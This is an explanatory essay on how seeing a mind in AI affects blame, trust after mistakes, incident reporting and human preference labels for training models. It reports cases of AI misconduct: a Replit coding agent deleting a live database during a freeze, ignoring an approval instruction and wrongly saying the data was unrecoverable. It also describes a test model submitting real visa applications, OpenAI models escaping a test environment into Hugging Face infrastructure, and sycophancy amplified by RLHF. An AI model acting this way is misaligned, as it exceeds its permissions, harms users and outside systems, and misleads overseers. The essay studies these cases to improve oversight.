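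The score depended mainly on when players sent their defenders, and less on when they attacked. Players who sent defenders late and a few at a time did best, but DefenseAI recommended sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. Even so, players who kept the same defensive strategy after a bad game often switched from attacking early to attacking late, and were much less likely to do so after a good game (p = .007). Parakh and Feigh conclude that players often corrected the wrong decision and held the wrong adviser responsible.

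The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the second. We cannot tell from players' moves whom they blamed, and the researchers did not analyse the ratings that players gave each adviser. Attack and defence used the same five aircraft, so a player who delayed an attack kept planes available to protect the carrier. That is a reasonable response to losing, even if a different change would have helped more. The game displayed every negative score as zero, which gave players little to learn from. The "best" strategy was only the one that had scored highest in these games.

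Parakh and Feigh did not measure how much mind players saw in the advisers, so we don't know whether seeing a mind influenced what the players changed. A follow-up could give OffenseAI a name and a reckless personality and leave DefenseAI as a plain program. If players then changed their attacks even more often after defensive mistakes, seeing a mind in OffenseAI would have drawn their attention to the wrong adviser.

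According to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, a manager interviewed by Wiles and colleagues works at an organisation with an AI agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" That question could start a proper investigation if people go on to examine Kevin's data, instructions and permissions. It would be less useful if they settled for an answer about Kevin's character. A careless human may improve after a reprimand, but a reprimand can improve a coding agent's later work only if something from the conversation carries over to its next task, such as a saved note or a changed instruction.

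### Trust after a mistake

Overseers also have to decide how far to trust a system after seeing it fail. Early research on what psychologists call algorithm aversion found that people often stopped using simple algorithms after even minor mistakes, and punished them more harshly than they punished human advisers. Other studies found that people preferred an algorithm to human judgement. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They point out that much of it used conventional tools that offered a single recommendation, so it may not apply to systems that write and draw.

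Seeing a mind in an AI could soften people's reaction to its errors. Colombatto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's trust in a humanlike agent was more resistant to change after they saw it make mistakes. This resistance helps an overseer if the mistake was a rare slip, but it is dangerous if the mistake was the first sign of a recurring fault.

Anthis and colleagues tested reactions to errors with a tool that generates diagrams from written prompts. Their 577 participants watched it attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use it themselves and earn 50 cents for each diagram it got right. The last column below shows what someone interested only in average earnings would bid if they expected the tool's success rate to stay the same.

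| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Break-even bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but they did not abandon the tool. Their bids fell by 6 cents, although the tool's record would have justified a fall of 20 cents. Participants had undervalued the tool when it was reliable, and their bids came closest to its real value when it failed half the time. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their skill.

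The researchers also expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones, since failures at simple tasks are more surprising and make a tool's performance seem harder to predict. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent, which could be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, because participants did not seem to assume that the tool would find the same tasks easy or hard as a person would, at least when they had a clear record of its errors in front of them. AI systems can fail at tasks people find easy even when they succeed at harder ones, so an overseer who judged the coding agent like a human programmer might check the difficult repair and ignore the routine clean-up.

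In *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026), 48 participants read stories about a human analyst working with an AI. Those who believed more strongly that automation is perfect blamed the analyst less and the AI more, the reverse of the moral crumple zone. The sample is small and the finding is correlational, but it is a reminder that people can trust a machine too much without seeing a mind in it, as they might with a calculator.

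### When a pattern looks like a glitch

Overseers can also make the opposite mistake by treating behaviour that seems to follow a goal as a series of unrelated faults. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that researchers treat seeing too much mind in AI as the only error that matters, and that they should also weigh the harms of seeing too little. The paper mainly discusses how this affects people who use AI, but the argument applies to oversight too.

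Overseers can tell a pattern from a run of unrelated faults by giving a system matched tasks that differ in only one respect, such as whether the work is described as safety research. They can do this without deciding whether the system has a mind. Suppose the coding agent has deleted files three times, each time after running short of disk space. The engineer could give it the same repair on two copies of the computer system, one with plenty of space and one nearly full, and repeat the test several times. If the agent deletes files only when space is short, the engineer can predict when it will do so again.

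Describing the agent as if it wanted something can help people oversee it. Chen and colleagues based their videos on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its physical mechanism, by its purpose, or by its apparent beliefs and goals. An engineer who thinks of the agent as trying to finish the repair may foresee that, if it can no longer delete files, it will look for another way to free up space. To prevent that, the engineer still needs to know which permissions and instructions make it possible, so describing the agent by its goals becomes a problem when it replaces the search for a mechanism.

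### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Explaining how language models work does not seem to stop people from seeing a mind in them. Chen and colleagues' machine video did not lower perceived mind, though it did make people more wary of contradictory answers. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) varied whether news stories described the models in humanlike or computational terms, and found no effect on how much mind 529 people saw in them. The small changes of wording in Hou and colleagues' experiment also had little effect on opinions about AI. Mechanical explanations may still be worth giving, because overseers can learn from them what kinds of failure to expect.

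Practice with a system's mistakes may do more. Among people who watched the companion video, those who answered questions with Theta before rating language models gave the models lower cognitive ratings than those who did the ratings first (5.41 versus 5.83). The difference was similar among people who watched the tool video, but there was no reliable difference across all four groups together. Theta was wrong half the time, so practice with a more accurate model might not have the same effect. In Colombatto and colleagues' task, participants were no less willing to take advice in the second half than in the first, even though more than a third of it was wrong. They received feedback only on attention checks, so they had little chance to learn how often the advice was wrong.

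Another approach is to protect the overseer's sense of responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI blocked the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants with one option made better decisions than the others but felt less responsible for a crash. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The paper is inconsistent about whether participants with one option shifted responsibility to the AI. Its abstract says that judgements of the AI did not change, but its results include a reliable difference in those judgements between people with one option and people with six.

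Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening responsibility, as long as the overseer still has a meaningful choice. Their experiment does not show that people who feel responsible are better at catching an AI's mistakes. Before the final emergency, the AI's restrictions never removed the right action, and in that emergency every action led to a crash, so overriding the AI could not have helped.

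Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies that treat AI agents as employees name a responsible person. They also suggest rules to stop managers from relying on a further review instead of checking the work themselves. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles gives the example of an email drafted with ChatGPT, which the sender will probably read first because their own name is at the bottom. It is plausible that signing work makes people check it, but the experiment did not test this. Researchers could randomly assign some managers to sign the documents they review, then compare how many errors the two groups catch and how many correct passages they flag by mistake.

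Naming a person as responsible for an AI's work could do harm if that person has no means to oversee it. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can intervene only if they understand what is happening and have the power to change it, and that poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility without that power. Parakh and Feigh suggest interfaces that show how much each decision contributed to a result, though they have not tested any. For the coding agent, such an interface could be a log that links every deletion to the instruction and permission behind it. Making the engineer answerable for the agent's work would protect the customer only if the engineer received that log while the records could still be recovered.

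## Does blaming the AI change which errors are reported?

The engineer can restore the customer's records without telling anyone that the coding agent deleted them. For a company or regulator to learn of the error, someone has to notice it, think it worth reporting, accept the possible consequences of reporting it and describe the cause. Blaming the AI could make each step more or less likely. An engineer may find it easier to write "the agent deleted the data" than to name a colleague, because no human gets into trouble, but readers of that report learn little about how to prevent the next deletion.

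The closest experiments measured feelings and intentions, and did not count actual reports:

| Step | What blaming the AI could do | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the error | Lead people who think the AI understands the task to check less | Experiments on errors caught and advice accepted |
| Thinking it worth reporting | Make the error seem less outrageous, because nobody meant it | Experiments on outrage at discrimination |
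| Accepting the personal cost | Offer an excuse, but also reveal that the person used AI | Experiments on willingness to disclose AI use |
| Describing the cause | Replace the permissions and instructions with a story about the agent's state of mind | Individual incidents and the forms used to report them |

### Less outrage when an algorithm discriminates

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, tested whether people react less strongly to an algorithm's wrongs than to a person's. They took the idea for their stories from a tool Amazon developed to screen job applications. The tool marked down CVs containing terms such as "women's chess club captain".

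In the main experiment, 770 US participants read about AeonTech, a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. An audit had traced this to the first stage of screening, where either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm gave women lower ratings than men. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they felt angry, outraged and disgusted. They also rated whether the specialist or algorithm was sexist, disliked women and did not want to hire them.

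Outrage averaged 61 when the algorithm discriminated and 73 when the human did. Participants saw less of a prejudiced motive in the algorithm, which statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage. The first 240 participants produced only a borderline result (p = .098), so the researchers recruited more. Adding participants after looking at the results makes a false positive more likely, but the difference held under a stricter test and appeared again in five further studies. The difference was smaller in the largest of these, which used a roughly representative British sample.

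Two later experiments tried to change the motive that people saw in an algorithm:

| Description of the algorithm | Perceived prejudiced motive | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Built by a company known for sexism (1–7) | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Built by a company known for equality (1–7) | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Like a human, with its own tastes and opinions (0–100) | 60 | 52 |
| A tool that computes information (0–100) | 46 | 52 |

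The sexist company's algorithm provoked as much outrage as a human who discriminated. However, participants may simply have been angry at the company. The humanlike description tests mind attribution more directly, and it increased the perceived motive by 13 points without increasing outrage.

Bigman and colleagues suggest that the humanlike description also made people more trusting and forgiving, which cancelled out the effect of seeing a prejudiced motive in the algorithm. Their statistical analysis does show an opposing effect, but it would show one whenever the description raised perceived motive without changing outrage and the two were correlated. They may be correlated because outraged people rate the algorithm as more prejudiced. In either case, giving a screening tool a personality would probably not make people angrier about its errors.

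*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reported the opposite result for motive. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. The poster's short abstract does not explain the conflict, so we should be cautious about assuming people always see less prejudice in machines.

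### Does less outrage mean fewer complaints?

Bigman and colleagues cite research in which outrage leads people to punish unfairness and act together against it, and warn that discrimination by algorithms may go "unnoticed and unopposed". Their experiments don't establish either part of that warning. In most of the stories, an audit had already uncovered the discrimination, so participants did not have to notice it themselves. Nobody had the chance to file a complaint either.

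In the study that came closest to measuring a response, 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies were slightly less outraged by an algorithm than by a human (6.2 versus 6.6 out of 7). But their support for a company apology, an internal audit or efforts to hire more women did not differ reliably between the two cases. A study of this size could miss a modest difference. Still, people may want an investigation even when they are less angry, since an audit can help fix a faulty program whether or not anyone meant harm.

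Among these employees, the gap between outrage at the human and outrage at the algorithm was larger for those who said they knew more about AI. This could matter inside companies, where the people best placed to find an algorithm's errors usually know the most about how it works.

In another experiment, 458 people rated their outrage at the company before and after learning about the discrimination. Their outrage rose from 24 to 65 when the company used an algorithm and from 11 to 60 when it used a human. The rise was smaller for the algorithm, but participants ended up about equally outraged because they had disliked the use of an algorithm from the start. If people complain once their anger reaches a certain level, the algorithm's errors might produce as many complaints as the human's.

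A perceived motive could matter more when people have to allege one in their complaint. Bigman and colleagues asked 225 men about a lawsuit for intentional discrimination, which requires proof of prejudice. Support for holding the company liable averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had rated the applicants and 67 when a human had. That difference is reasonable given the legal question, but it also suggests that victims who think only intentional discrimination counts may not complain about an algorithm.

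Weaker outrage is not necessarily a mistake, and Bigman and colleagues do not call it one. Algorithms may be easier to correct than people, but they can also affect many more applicants than one specialist can, so an unintended error may be more urgent to report. Researchers could test the effect on reporting by giving participants a working complaint form and a set of hiring decisions made by either an algorithm or a person, then comparing how many submit the form in each case.

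### The cost of admitting AI use

Reporting an error may require someone to reveal that they were using AI, and people get less credit for work they do with AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) examined whether workers expect to be judged for using AI and whether they are right, in four preregistered experiments with more than 4,400 participants. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

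In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or a conventional dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell others which tool they had used.

Their fears were partly justified. In the second experiment, 1,215 participants rated fictional employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They thought the employees who used AI were lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the others. The employee's age, sex and occupation made no difference.

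The other two experiments show that this penalty depends on who is judging and on the task. In one, 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and those who never did. The managers' pay depended on their candidate's performance. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer other users. In the last experiment, with 1,006 participants, the penalty disappeared for a digital task that suited AI, such as writing personalised emails, and AI users seemed slightly better suited to it.

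Other studies have found similar penalties when people judge members of a familiar profession. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed identical code and rated its author's competence 9% lower if they believed the author had used AI. Women and older workers faced a larger penalty, unlike the fictional employees in Reif and colleagues' experiment. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people rated doctors who advertised their use of AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it.

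The penalty for using AI can cause employees to hide that they use it, according to the page for the Duke University Fuqua School of Business podcast *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, with Reif and colleagues. The evidence that people hide their use is weaker than the evidence for the penalty, because participants in the first experiment only imagined a task and predicted what they would disclose.

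### How AI could disappear from an error's record

Suppose an analyst pastes a chatbot's summary into a report without telling anyone, and the summary contains an invented sales figure. When a customer finds the error, the analyst calls it a typing mistake. The company might then ask the analyst to proofread more carefully, while colleagues keep using the same chatbot without a warning. If several people hide chatbot errors this way, the company's records will show careless employees and no problem with the chatbot.

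This last step is an inference from the disclosure experiments. Reif and colleagues asked about ordinary work, before anything had gone wrong, and an error could change what people are willing to say. An analyst who is already in trouble may would rather seem lazy than incompetent, and mention the chatbot as an excuse. Dong and Bocian's participants judged their own selfish choice less harshly when an AI had approved it. But the excuse will fail if colleagues think using the chatbot was itself careless, as some of the British participants who judged Robin's blog post may have thought.

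Hidden AI use is also more likely in some jobs than others. An analyst can copy text from a personal AI account and leave no trace at work. A coding agent logs its commands, so an engineer would find it harder to hide its use. The engineer would also have less reason to hide it on a team where everybody uses coding agents.

### Two reports of one deletion

A case similar to our overnight example occurred in July 2025, when the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. Lemkin was already describing the test on social media, so he had little reason to hide his use of AI. An employee who had used the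 agent without permission would have had much more reason to hide it.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced a confession. It had run commands without authorisation, "panicked" when database queries came back empty and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. An incident report could repeat this account in one line, "the agent panicked and deleted the database". A more useful report would separate the conditions that made the deletion possible:

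| What the report records | What an investigator could do about it |
|---|---|
| The agent panicked | Ask for a calmer agent, with no clear way to build or test one |
| The agent could still run commands during the freeze | Block changes technically instead of relying on an instruction |
| The agent could reach the live database during development work | Separate the development and live databases |
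| Queries came back empty before the deletion | Repeat the task on a copy, with and without empty results |
| The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but it could | Show users their recovery options outside the conversation with the agent |

The causes in the lower rows are partly reconstructed from Fortune's account, and a real investigation would check them against the commands, permission settings and logs. A missing backup does not belong on the list, because Lemkin recovered the data himself, although the agent had said this would not work.

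That false statement is also a reason to distrust the confession. A language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour without access to the real cause, so investigators should record "I panicked" as part of the agent's output and look for independent evidence. The confession was still useful because it mentioned the empty queries, which would give an investigator something to test.

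Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring data and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. Each measure would still protect a customer if the next agent failed for a different reason.

Public databases described the case differently. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) has a summary, labeled as AI-generated, that says the assistant "ignored explicit instructions" and invented data "to cover up the error". The entry also refers to permanent data loss, but Fortune later reported that Lemkin got the data back. The title on the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page says the agent reportedly executed "unauthorized destructive commands" during a freeze,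 which describes the action without giving the agent a motive. Neither the OECD's summary nor that title mentions the access that made the deletion possible.

A report can describe an AI's unexpected behaviour clearly without saying what the AI wanted. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there, none of which the department processed. This description includes the task, the condition and the action, which together suggest the obvious precaution of keeping test systems away from live websites.

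### What official forms ask about cause

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), covers what went wrong with the system, the effects and the likely cause. In the final report, providers must also give their view of possible root causes. They answer in open text boxes, with no separate fields for instructions, permissions or the system's actions, so they could either reconstruct the incident carefully or just write that the AI panicked.

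The form has no question about whether the AI intended the harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts an incident as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. The cause can be indirect, so a provider has to report an incident in which its AI misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on that reading to make a harmful treatment decision.

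However, the guidance excludes harm caused by unexpected use or "unexpected errors by the system-users". Blaming the human rather than the AI could therefore remove an incident from the official record. This is a risk if the people who prepare reports think like the participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' lending stories, who assigned more responsibility to an employee when the employee's partner was an AI. The provider also has an interest in finding the user at fault. The draft limits this exclusion by covering misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen, and the form requires an explanation if a provider concludes after its first report that an incident was not reportable.

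The guidance also protects evidence about the cause. Providers must investigate without delay and tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation, such as by changing log files or updating the software. A provider generally has 15 days to report, but only 10 after a death and 2 after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and add the cause later.

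These duties do not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products and still lists the incident guidance as a draft. Our coding agent's deletion would probably fall outside the rules anyway, because repairing a payment page is not normally a high-risk use.

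Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the associated code of practice is more specific about causes. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report under the code must include the chain of events, the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them, any safeguards that failed and relevant patterns, such as near misses. A report on the Replit deletion in this format would have to explain more than that "the agent panicked". Following the code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the law.

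### Would protection from blame produce more reports?

Both European reporting schemes state that a report is not an admission of fault. Aviation has long offered stronger protection, and pilots who report their own mistakes can avoid some penalties. The reasoning is that people will be more open about an error if the report cannot easily be used against them.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends trying something similar for AI developers. It proposes legal protection for those who report early and candidly, mandatory reporting of near misses, and independent investigations of serious cases. Its main example is from that July, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but California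 officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think similar incidents may not be reportable in Europe in future.

The United States is also developing a federal process. Hoefer reports that the White House's AI task force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing a way to do so. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

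The aviation model may only partly apply to AI. Individual pilots who report errors fear losing their licences, whereas companies that develop AI fear losing customers as well as being fined. Even if a regulator promises not to fine a company, its customers may still leave. The social penalty that Reif and colleagues measured is even harder to remove by law, because it comes from coworkers who think less of people who use AI.

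Employers could reduce this problem by making disclosure automatic. If every incident report at the engineer's company included the logs of any AI system that had worked on the affected files, the engineer would not have to decide whether to mention the coding agent. The logs would not cover text copied from a private chatbot account, and employees who feel watched might move more of their work to private accounts.

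## Does it distort the human ratings used to train and evaluate models?

Developers use human ratings to train models and to choose between versions. These ratings therefore influence a model earlier than incident reports, which reveal some faults only after people have started using it. Developers often show a rater two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The rater's choice is called a preference label.

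If raters favour answers that seem to come from a thoughtful or caring mind, training on their labels could make a model sound more thoughtful without making it more accurate. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, such as whether a confident tone hides errors. But no published study appears to have measured both how much mind raters see in a model and how accurate their preference labels are.

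### From a choice to a score

Raters cannot judge every answer a model produces during training. Developers therefore use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts what raters would choose. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

*P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))*

Here *a* and *b* are the scores of answers A and B, and *e* is about 2.718. The chance that raters choose A is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95% of the time. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

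Suppose an engineer asks why the payment page keeps crashing, and a model produces one correct answer and one wrong one. When both are worded plainly, raters score the correct answer 0.4 points higher. If the wrong answer instead opens by saying the model has thought carefully about what the engineer needs, raters score it 0.6 points higher than before, which puts it 0.2 points ahead of the correct one.

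| Wording of the wrong answer | Score of the correct answer | Score of the wrong answer | Chance that raters choose the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.4 | 0 | 60% |
| Sounds more thoughtful | 0.4 | 0.6 | 45% |

The reward model in this example predicts the raters' choices perfectly, so the error comes from their labels. If raters prefer the same kind of wording in many pairs, the reward model can learn to score that wording higher even on topics that no rater has judged.

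Training can then amplify the preference. Raters preferred the wrong answer only narrowly, but a program that always keeps the higher-scoring answer will choose it every time. In best-of-N selection, a model generates several answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose the model gives the thoughtful-sounding wrong answer 20% of the time and the plain correct answer otherwise. The wrong answer wins whenever it appears at least once, which happens 59% of the time with four attempts and 97% with 16. Reinforcement learning works more gradually, by making high-scoring answers more likely, and developers usually limit how far it can move a model from its starting point.

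*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The paper defines "reward tilt" as the difference between the reward model's scores for an answer that goes along with a user's mistake and for one that corrects it. If the tilt favours agreement, stronger selection for high-scoring answers should make the model agree more. How often that happens depends on how well the reward model recognises an accurate correction, so the paper measures the tilt on questions with known answers.

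### When a bias cancels out

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. If an AI wrote both answers and a rater who dislikes AI takes 0.5 points off each, the correct answer still wins 60% of the time. The result is also unchanged if a rater is equally impressed by all AI answers. A general tendency to see a mind in AI therefore should not distort these labels, but they could be distorted if one answer seems more thoughtful, confident or effortful than the other.

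The same bias does matter when raters compare an AI's answer with a human's, for example to find out whether a model writes as well as a professional. If the two answers are equally good, taking 0.5 points off only the AI's score reduces its chance of winning from 50% to 38%. The bias can only have this effect if the rater knows or guesses which answer came from the AI.

Real biases may not cancel out when raters compare two AI answers. Someone might accept a technical explanation from an AI but find its sympathy insincere. Their belief about AI minds would then lower their rating of the sympathetic answer more, even though an AI wrote both.

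### How much does the source label matter?

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on this question, all on creative writing. The 16 preregistered experiments ran between March 2023 and June 2024 with 27,491 participants. Participants were told that either an AI or a person had written a poem or story, then rated it. The text was the same either way, and ChatGPT had written nearly all the samples. Attributing the writing to AI lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

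The researchers tried to reduce this penalty by changing how much mind people saw in the AI. In a study described in their *Online Appendix*, some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, while others read about its cognitive abilities or about quantum computers. In a pretest, the article on emotion had made people think AI was more emotionally capable. But the penalty was about the same whichever article participants read.

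Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture did not reduce the penalty either. In one experiment with 864 people, these details made it larger (p = .006), but three further experiments with between 908 and 1,280 people each did not reproduce that result. People who thought the author understood human feelings tended to like the writing more, and in several experiments this statistically accounted for the penalty. Although this correlation suggests that perceived experience matters, the experiments that tried to increase it suggest that it does not. Readers may have credited the author with understanding because they already liked the writing.

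Raj and colleagues favor authenticity as the explanation. Participants saw writing they attributed to AI as less authentic, and this accounted for the penalty in every experiment that measured it. This explanation has a similar weakness, since participants rated authenticity after reading the text. But the penalty itself is well established, and it also appeared when participants read prize-winning stories by humans. They rated these stories 0.39 points lower on average if they thought an AI had written them, and the drop was the same if they thought a person had written them with AI's help. Raj told Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the experiments did not test the quality of AI writing, because the text never changed.

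Preference labels record choices between two texts, and Haverals and Martin (2025) tested such choices directly in *The human-authorship halo*. They took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident in different styles, and asked GPT-4 to write its own version of each. Then 556 people chose which of two passages better matched a given style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw true ones and some saw swapped ones. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

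| Labels | People who chose the AI's passage | AI judges' choices of the AI's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People slightly preferred the AI's passages when they did not know who had written them, but not when they knew. Swapping the true labels changed how often people chose the AI's passages by 13.7 percentage points. This is about 0.56 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, close to the 0.6 that the thoughtful wording added in our example. A label can therefore change which of two closely matched answers people prefer, but it would rarely make them prefer a clearly worse one.

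The labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so Queneau's reputation may explain some of the effect on people. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested these only on the AI judges. Those judges were much more biased than people, with a difference of 34.3 points between true and swapped labels. Developers increasingly use AI models to rate outputs in place of people, which could make the bias worse if the models are shown who wrote each text.

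A lower rating does not always mean people will avoid the AI's work. Abel, of Bowdoin College, asked 654 people to assess the beginning of a short story and then measured how much they would pay or work to finish it. People rated the story lower if they thought an AI had written it, but they spent just as long reading it and were willing to pay and work just as much for the rest. A developer that relied only on the ratings would underestimate demand for the AI's story.

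Labels can also affect comparisons between AI models. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six GPT or Claude models after reading a page that described either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still there, although the description had made no difference to the quality of their work.

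Perceived intelligence is close to agency, so this is evidence that a description can change how much mind people see in a model, and that the change can last after they have had some experience with it. But participants rated one model each and never chose between two answers. Morabito and colleagues suggest that public leaderboards measure users' expectations at least as much as the models' abilities, which goes beyond their evidence, particularly for leaderboards that hide the models' names until people have voted.

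### Confidence and human-like style

Raters can still see a model's writing style when its name is hidden. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that style affects judgements of accuracy, though the models it tested are now several generations old. The researchers asked these models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or with caution and uncertainty. One group of raters judged the overall quality of each answer, another marked its errors and a third rated how assertive it was. The researchers marked the errors in a subset of answers themselves, as a standard for comparison.

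Raters missed many of the factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without special instruction, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality ratings (.68). Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the influence could run in either direction, because raters may think a good answer sounds more assertive. The comparison with their own error counts is stronger evidence of bias, although they knew what they were testing when they counted. They did not ask raters how much mind they saw in the models. Raters may infer from an assertive answer that its author knows the subject, which is a judgement about agency, or they may just find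 firm sentences easier to believe.

Warm, human-like wording may have the opposite effect. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, devised a measure of human-like tone that uses an older language model, GPT-2, to estimate how naturally a text follows "he said" or "she said" compared with "it said":

*human-like tone = log [P("he said" or "she said" + text) / P("it said" + text)]*

A greeting such as "Hello!" scores above zero because people usually say it, while computer code scores below zero. The researchers applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples, including five collections of human preferences, and found that people tended to prefer the less human-like answer. In a smaller user study, people found that phrases such as "happy to help" made answers longer without adding information, and that it was misleading for a model to claim it could imagine a feeling.

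The measure mostly detects warmth and informality, so this result is compatible with the findings on assertiveness. High-scoring texts used "I" more often and were less analytical, so a carefully reasoned answer would probably score low. Raters may therefore reward signs of agency, such as apparent expertise, while penalising signs of experience, such as claims to have feelings. Comparing the studies suggests this but does not establish it, because raters were not asked about agency or experience in either study.

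The preference for less human-like answers could also be partly about length, since those answers tended to be longer in these collections and preference datasets tend to favour long answers. The models' answers sounded more human-like than ordinary web text, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to later stages of training. If raters dislike this tone, preference labels are an unlikely source of it. Models may instead have learned it from example conversations written for them to imitate.

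Other features of an answer may affect ratings more than confidence or warmth. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 models in late 2023. Participants had first scored how much they valued seven qualities, and helpfulness and factual accuracy each averaged nearly 90 out of 100. Yet an answer's length, formatting and refusal language predicted their ratings at least as well as text-based measures of those seven qualities.

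That comparison may be unfair to the participants, because counting an answer's words is much easier than detecting from its wording whether it is accurate. People who valued a quality did give higher ratings to models that other participants thought were good at it. The seven qualities did not include seeming to have a mind, so we cannot use the analysis to compare that with length.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only tiny differences between chosen and rejected answers in another collection of preferences. The answers that raters chose averaged 956 characters, compared with 940 for those they rejected, and expressed slightly more joy and love and slightly less anger. Such small differences are a reason to doubt that tone decides most individual choices. They could still do harm, because selecting the best of many answers can turn a slight preference into a consistent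 habit.

### Does seeing a mind make a rater less accurate?

The closest evidence concerns raters' attitudes to AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people tables from company reports and an AI's suggestions for the carbon emissions figures in them. Participants had to accept or correct each suggestion. A week earlier, they had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation in what seemed to be an unrelated survey.

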